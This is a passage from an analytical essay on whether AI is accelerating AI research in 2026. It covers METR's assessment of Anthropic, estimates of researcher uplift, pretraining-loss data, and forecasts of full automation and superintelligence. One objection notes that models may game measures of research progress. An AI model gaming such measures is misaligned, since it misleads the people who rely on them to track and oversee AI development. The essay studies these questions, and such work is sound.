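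Naam's figure is far more pessimistic than the estimates of r, most of which are close to 1 or above it. They can't all be good guides to an automated laboratory. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

Other sceptics compare AI research with systems that become harder to improve as they grow. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects friction to reduce the gains, with more agents bringing more repetition and waste. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence would make the next one harder. A post on Princeton CITP's blog uses the example of chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements in play. If designing better machines works the same way, and a machine's rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of its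 intelligence, its intelligence will grow only slightly faster than linearly.

The best reply to all of these comparisons may be the recent history of mathematics, which Dwarkesh Patel uses as a precedent in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Nobody would have predicted this from the previous centuries of mathematics, when people made progress at human speed. Patel argues that AI research shares the feature that made such rapid progress possible, which is that a computer can check many of the results and so let models practise thousands of times.

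Mathematics is an encouraging precedent for how soon AI could do AI research, but a less useful guide to what would happen next, because testing a proof doesn't require a large training run. Cindy Wu objected that the hardest part of AI research is defining a measure of progress that models can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements found on narrow tests often apply widely. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it now generates images as well as text. His examples show that researchers could measure a good deal of general progress, but they would still have to wait for chips.

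### Picturing a workforce that multiplies

People underestimate exponential growth even when all the numbers are in front of them. The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 reaches about 22,000 five steps later. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue such series by intuition, and two-thirds of them often guessed less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. Lammers, Crusius and Gast found the same error outside the laboratory in 2020, when Americans thought coronavirus cases were rising in a straight line. The bias affects intuition more than professional forecasts, because an economist with a spreadsheet can extend a curve correctly, but intuition still influences which results people dismiss as absurd.

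Nobody has worked in an organisation that could create experienced colleagues and double their number every few months. Even the American aircraft industry of the Second World War expanded by hiring adults who already existed. To make such a pace easier to imagine, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) asks readers to picture the last century's changes happening in a decade. The twelve years between the first atomic bomb and the first satellite would then pass in about fourteen months.

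In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball (2026) expects that most people could miss even a dramatic speed-up from automated AI research in its early stages, partly because it would happen out of public view. He expects that commentators would then call automation another empty promise. He compares outsiders to a pedestrian who sees one sports car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. The difference is enormous to the drivers, but the pedestrian just sees two very fast cars. Ball's scenarios for automated research range from efficiency gains a fifth larger than today's to gains ten times as large.

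In Hanson's model, the wider economy might give little warning of a new growth mode. In one illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate in 2041 by only 6%, for example from 3% a year to 3.2%. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson concedes that this sounds fantastic, but replies that forecasts of the effects of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic to people living before them.

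That reply removes a reason for disbelief, but it isn't evidence that an explosion will happen. People would also have struggled to imagine thousands of things that never happened, including von Foerster's infinite population. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Dan Williams, 2026) starts from the principle that "crazy things rarely happen" and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but Williams finds no sceptical argument strong enough to rule out an explosion.

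Research on exponential growth shows that people misjudge where an exponential curve will lead if it continues. It doesn't help in deciding whether the curve will continue, so it favours either side less than it may seem to. If American aircraft production had kept doubling every eleven months after 1944, factories would have built more than four million military aircraft in 1949. A forecaster who corrected for the bias but assumed that the doubling would continue would have been far more wrong than one who guessed that output would stay the same.

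## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

No AI company had fully automated its research by November 2026, but AI was already doing enough of the work to have a measurable effect. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. AI wrote over 90% of the company's code and led about a quarter of its research, and staff estimated that it made them about 12 times faster. The company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, so they could all be right.

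### Four measures of automation

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest of these to measure, but it is the least informative about research. At Anthropic it was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, and over 80% in May 2026. The latest figure, reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), comes from a securities filing. Since the share can't go above 100%, it will soon stop reflecting improvements in AI.

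The amount of code per engineer has no such limit. Anthropic put it at 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026, and the filing put it at over 45 times in the third. That is more than a fivefold rise in one quarter, and nobody thinks research sped up that much. Anthropic had already said the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

The share of research that AI leads more closely matches the definition of full automation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

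Uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, than they would have without any AI. The median estimate was about 4 times as much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average uplift in informal polls was about 12. If AI had done 26% of the work instantly and given no help with the rest, Amdahl's law would have limited the speed-up to 1.35 times. An uplift of several times must therefore come mainly from AI's help with work that people still lead.

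The speed of AI progress is how fast models get better. It rises much less than uplift does, because models also improve through larger training runs, and because researchers who think faster still have to wait for experiments.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Over 80% (May) | Over 90% (September) |
| Research led by AI | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
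| Uplift, by staff estimates | 4 (March) | About 12 (October) |
| Speed of progress, compared with the rate before AI helped much | Under 2 (August, Anthropic's estimate) | About 2 (October, METR's estimate) |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The estimate of doubled speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of the team had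 turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark is of little use over several years, because models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. The index avoids this problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing, which in its usual form gives:

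expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Since models and benchmarks share one scale, a model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the capability scores before a certain date and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

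METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmarks are, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Capability has no natural unit, so the measured speed of progress depends on the assumed gaps in difficulty between benchmarks.

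The estimate also depends on which models are included. With only released models, the data looked like a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, with no lasting change in pace. Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, notes that Anthropic's own technical reports had suggested this. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits them with raising the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Fitting two straight lines also can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by comparing several curve shapes, including a quadratic and an exponential. If Anthropic's progress is speeding up gradually, 1.9 is an average over the past year and the current pace is faster.

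Two results suggest a smaller speed-up. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic also seems to have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make any later increase look larger.

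After weighing this and the confidential evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how its figures relate to broader abilities.

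METR is less sure how much of the speed-up is due to AI, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

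Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and used it on most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said these details could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Readers can compare the figure of 1.9 with public benchmark data, but they have to take the 80% on trust. They also have to trust METR's finding, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

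### What Anthropic had told the public

Before METR's visit, the public had to rely on Anthropic's own risk reports. The February 2026 report argued that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's review agreed with the conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging their own speed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, METR objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

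In April, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration due to AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident that the figure was below 2 because its most concrete tests were saturating. Anthropic was even less confident in the private version of the August report, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

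The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety commitments, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

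A rule that depends on a factor of exactly 2 is hard to apply when reasonable methods give estimates anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of comparison period makes it harder, since twice the rate of an unusually slow period is less than twice the fastest sustained rate.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more in three steps.

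First, models improve through software and through larger training runs, and AI has sped up only the software. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from software. To double the total while training compute grows as before, software progress has to speed up by this factor:

speed-up in software progress = 1 + 1/s

The answer is 3 if software supplied half of earlier progress, and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because she is uncertain about both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

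Second, software progress needs experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is one. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed after several months is about 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

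Cotra means researchers who do everything ten times faster, and she doubts Anthropic could have matched the effect by hiring more people, no matter how many.

The second step is the least certain, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how well labour can replace experiments. The table shows the results of this step for other elasticities, again assuming that computing power makes up half of research spending.

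| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift for software progress 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Infinite | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.71 | 5.3 | 11 | 23 |
| 0.83 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |

If METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, the elasticity can't be as low as 0.5 unless AI has also made experiments more informative or reduced the compute they need. An elasticity above 0.5 would be evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck. A sceptic could instead start from a low elasticity and conclude that something other than AI must have caused much of the speed-up.

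Cotra may also have allowed too little for the third step. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, r is 1 and researchers never duplicate each other's work. After six months at 2.5 times the usual pace, efficiency is 2.3 times what it would have been. Research effort then has to be 2.3 times higher to make up for the harder ideas. Because labour has only half the weight in research effort, the uplift has to rise about fivefold, from 6 to over 30. With an r of 2, it only has to reach about 14. So an uplift near 10 is consistent with a sustained doubling only if ideas in AI are getting harder to find fairly slowly or most of the speed-up is very recent.

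### What researchers report about their own speed

Anthropic staff's estimate of 12 only weakly confirms Cotra's 10, although the two are close. The 12 came from Slack polls in which employees used emoji reactions to answer questions about the company's most capable internal model, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation could have given anything from 4 to 30, so many different poll results would have been consistent with it.

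People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. They believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools were much weaker than today's. The developers' inexperience with them also explains part of the error. In February 2026 METR published newer data on how much AI speeds up developers. By then, according to Kwa (2026), so many developers preferred to use AI that METR could no longer run the same kind of trial.

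METR (2026) surveyed workers outside Anthropic and found much smaller gains. The median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. Speed probably rises more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the mismatch is another reason to discount self-reports.

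The amount of code offers a less subjective estimate. Thomas Kwa of METR assumes that Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that they divide their time sensibly. With an elasticity of one between code and everything else, 8 times as much code implies:

uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8

The uplift hardly depends on the elasticity, staying between 2.7 and 2.9 for values from 0.5 to 2. If code is a poor substitute for other research work, AI must have made coding much faster to yield 8 times as much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers must have moved more of their time into coding, so a smaller gain in coding speed explains the same output.

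Kwa's central estimate is somewhat lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up trivial code more than important code. The estimate could fall further because developers may write more code for the same task when they use AI. In METR's trial, they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much, and correcting for the middle of that range lowers the uplift to about 2. But Kwa doesn't count AI's help with thinking, reading or writing, so the true figure could also be higher.

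Kwa made this estimate in July. Putting the third quarter's 45-fold figure into the same equations gives an uplift of 6.7 at an elasticity of one, but the result ranges from 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 12 at an elasticity of 2. This range includes Cotra's estimate and, barely, the poll results. The method gave stable results earlier only because of a mathematical coincidence near 8. Much of the extra code may also be of little use. Kwa says METR staff generate things like dashboards that nobody would have written by hand.

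In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work at four times their normal speed. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate is higher than that forecast, but it doesn't show that the polls were right. The evidence is consistent with an uplift of about 3 to somewhat over 10 by October. If the true figure is in the lower half of that range, METR overestimated either the acceleration or AI's part in it.

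### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

A laboratory can double its research pace without starting self-sustaining acceleration. In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research was to this point. They found that acceleration sustains itself if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9%, based on the uplift engineers had reported since coding agents appeared.

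Because ideas get harder to find, a laboratory with a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips would have to raise its productivity 15% per point to keep its pace. Over ten points, that compounds to about a fourfold rise. At 9% per point, productivity rises only 2.4-fold, so progress slows even though AI is helping more and more.

The 9% comes from spreading the reported uplift over the points that models gained on the index. For example, if uplift doubled while the index rose by eight points, the gain would be 9% per point. The threshold depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, which is uncertain, and the 9% depends on self-reports that METR distrusts. Uplift also overstates the gain in productivity when experiments have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that the return has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

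METR's assessment, published seven weeks later, suggests that the 9% figure is out of date but doesn't show that the return has passed 15%. That threshold applies to a laboratory whose outside inputs stay fixed, and Anthropic's chips and staff were growing while its progress doubled. The calculation also depends on how much uplift each index point adds, not on the total uplift. Staff estimates of uplift tripled between March and October, from 4 to 12. Taken at face value, that would exceed 15% per point if the company's best model had gained fewer than eight points in those seven months. But the two polls asked different people in different ways, and Anthropic's internal index uses a different scale from the public one that Cunningham and colleagues used.

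### Faster learning at OpenAI

Another kind of evidence is the average loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, which OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen. If the model gives a probability of 50% to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is 0.69, and at 60% the loss falls to 0.51.

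In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is especially surprising because loss normally falls more and more slowly. For example, if each tenfold increase in training compute removed a tenth of the remaining loss, a loss of 1.00 would fall by 0.10 after the first increase and by 0.09 after the second.

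A sevenfold speedup on this measure doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster overall. Loss and the capability index use different units, and a small drop in loss can correspond to a large gain in ability or no noticeable one. The record also doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI and how much from better data, new methods or larger training runs. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would put the largest effect in the future. Still, the data make it less likely that the acceleration at Anthropic is a quirk of one company's benchmarks.

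### Evidence on research judgement

AI is best at work with a fixed goal and a clear score. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Full automation also requires AI to decide what is worth trying, and there is conflicting evidence about how well it can do this.

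*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the most favourable result. It compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill could not decide the outcome. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best expert attempt on each task. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If this efficiency carried over to full-size research, it would directly ease the compute bottleneck.

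Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, the test is better for measuring improvement between models than for comparing them with people.

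*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether a model can pick which of two AI safety proposals experts preferred, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Someone guessing at random would do that well about one time in 25, so even this score is weak evidence of skill. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reported a rerun of the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The lower scores could be luck, but they show no sign of the rapid improvement seen in *TasteVal*.

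The difference probably comes from feedback. In *TasteVal* a model can run an experiment, see that it was wrong and try something else, and developers can train models on thousands of similar tasks. A model comparing two proposals gets no result to learn from, and the right answer is whatever experienced people think. Choosing a year-long research programme is more like comparing proposals. But safety research may be a poor guide to the rest of AI research, where a laboratory can often measure directly whether an idea worked.

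### From partial to full automation

The figures from 2026 show that partial automation can noticeably speed up AI research, unless METR is badly wrong about the cause. They are much less informative about what would happen after full automation, because AI's contribution so far has been small by comparison. With an uplift of around 10, elasticities of 0.83 and 1 lead to nearly the same predictions, which diverge widely only when the workforce grows a thousandfold or more. The acceleration at Anthropic fits both elasticities, so it can't be used to determine which would apply to an automated laboratory.

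METR found that AI could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Benchmarks of well-specified tasks saturate first, so the tests that showed the acceleration most clearly will soon be of little use for measuring further progress.

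## What this implies for the timing of recursive self-improvement

The timing of recursive self-improvement depends on when full automation arrives, how much AI speeds up research before then, and how fast progress moves afterwards. Predicting one of these doesn't settle the others. For example, if one laboratory fully automates its research in 2027 with an r of 0.8, its progress jumps and then slows down. If another does so in 2033 with an r of 1.4, its progress could keep accelerating, even though it automated six years later.

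*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, because AI was already better at research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised. He treats it as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The pace of progress doubled without running into a shortage of chips, which counts against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck argument, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

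Forecasters also use the same words for different events. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, places the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement, so in that usage it has already begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may mean when they discuss timelines, including when a system with particular abilities is developed and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

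### When full automation might arrive

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He describes this as "an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". This is weaker than full automation, because the system only has to be able to build a successor, even if it does so more slowly and at greater cost than a human team would.

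Clark starts from benchmark results. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. On a test of reproducing published research, the score rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. AI was further behind at improving raw language models, scoring 25% to 28% compared with 51% for human teams. The Athanor agents have since roughly matched a developer's own version of its model.

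Clark then argues that AI research mostly consists of enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Inventions on the scale of the transformer are rare. So AI could automate its own development without radical new ideas, which he thought it could not yet produce, though progress would be slower than with them. He considers the case for automating engineering much stronger than the case for automating research, and expects that the first model to train its successor will be a small one well behind the frontier.

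In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said the company might miss them. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI met the first goal, because "intern" could mean many levels of skill. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI uses agents that run code to help train, evaluate and secure its future models. But GPT-6, released in September 2026, failed some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. An intern would probably fail some of them too, so these failures don't show that OpenAI missed the goal.

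#### Extending the trend in task length

Chan and colleagues expect that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months. They extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes with a success rate of about 50%. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

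The date depends heavily on which of these rates continues. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, so the horizon has to double a little over five more times to reach that length. It would do so in June 2027 if each doubling takes three months, in May 2028 if each takes five, and in spring 2029 if each takes seven. The mid-2028 forecast therefore already allows for a considerable slowdown, or for projects much longer than three months.

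The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the length of tasks that Opus 4.6 completes half the time. The interval is wide because METR's tests contain few very long tasks and the model completed most of the others. At a doubling time of three months, its two ends are 11 months apart. Completing tasks half the time is also far from full automation, because someone still has to check the work to find the failures.

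#### Extending the trend at Anthropic

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's conclusion that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

The share rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same points, the usual choice for a share that can't pass 100%, reaches 99% in April 2027. Five months of data is too little to tell which shape is right. Even at 100%, people might still be supervising.

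#### The AI Futures Project

The most aggressive detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, whose April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, showed AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had been running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move those events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July their preliminary figure was 75%. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029.

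METR's report returned the forecast to its starting point. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". By their definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. That threshold is closer to Cotra's "parity" than to full automation, because people could still improve the company's results after its AI reached it. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

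The group used several methods:

- Continuing the recent pace of improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Continuing the growth in staff's own estimates of uplift gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027.
- Projecting how much uplift each point on the capabilities index brings gives July or December 2027.

The agreement between them is less impressive than it looks, because they draw on about a year of data from the same company.

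The group's full model gives the earliest date. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, half of them reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of the model had given that much acceleration less than a 4% chance. The remaining simulations are therefore the extreme ones from a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong, and the group couldn't establish why. The date is later if the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

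Other people who take rapid automation seriously are more cautious. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In a conversation reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the economist Ege Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he may have meant automation of the whole economy.

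| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI's target | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 |
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Near full automation at Anthropic | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
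| Lifland and colleagues | A company would prefer its AI to the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same event | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, reported by Patel | Intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, reported by Patel | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |

None of these events is exactly full automation, and most of them could happen first.

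### How partial automation changes the date

Partial automation brings full automation closer by speeding up the research that leads to it. If full automation is four years away at the pace of 2024, a laboratory that works at twice that pace gets there in two. Much of the change in the AI Futures Project's forecast comes from this effect. Using its straight-line method, the project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 even if the pace never rises above its recent level.

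The calculation assumes that AI approaches every capability it still lacks at the same rate. Suppose most research tasks need another four years of progress at the old pace, but judging which long research programmes will pay off needs ten. At twice the pace, AI would master most tasks in two years and the last one in five. Progress on that last task may also be harder to speed up, because a company that trains AI on the results of year-long programmes has to wait a year for each result. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would limit progress.

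Even if full automation comes late, progress could be fast before then. Under the bottleneck formula, a laboratory with 95% of its work automated could do its research up to 20 times faster, provided it had enough chips. It might make several years' worth of progress while people still did the last 5%. The date of full automation would therefore be a poor guide to when society would notice the effects.

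### Superintelligence within a year

The boldest extrapolation from the 2026 data is in Cotra's essay on METR's report. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

The timing depends on how strongly the acceleration compounds. An "old year" is a year of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, and the company now makes about two old years of progress per calendar year. The table shows how far it would get if each old year of progress raised the pace by a fixed percentage.

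| Rise in pace per old year of progress | Progress after 12 months | Progress after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 old years | 4 old years |
| 25% | 2.3 old years | 7.2 old years |
| 41% | 2.6 old years | Unlimited |
| 100% | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If Anthropic's pace doubled over the two old years of progress it made up to October 2026 (an old year is the progress made in a year at the old pace), the pace rose about 41% per old year. If that continues, the calculated pace becomes infinite after 20 months, but in the first 12 months the company makes little more progress than it would at a constant pace. For superintelligence to arrive within a year, either the compounding has to be stronger or superintelligence has to be less than three old years away.

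According to Linch, if the doubling in pace was a one-time jump, extrapolation suggests that AI will surpass people in every cognitive field no earlier than 2028 or 2029. If the pace keeps doubling, to four and then eight times its old level, Linch considers 2027 plausible.

Tadepalli (2026) initially endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt how much of the acceleration AI had caused (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times faster, even with no change in AI's help. But a company has a limited number of chips to move into experiments, so acceleration from this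 source can't be extrapolated indefinitely.

Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift implausible. He assumes that a company would need about 50 times as many people to match researchers who each work seven times as fast. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, then, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest AI. By the same calculation, the headcount figure implies an uplift of only 1.3.

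The survey is weaker evidence than it first appears. Its respondents, who were researchers, compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older but still useful model, while the figure of seven is relative to having no AI. OpenAI may also have gained less than Anthropic. But the choice of comparison alone can't easily explain an answer so far below seven, and that answer supports METR's own caution about staff estimates.

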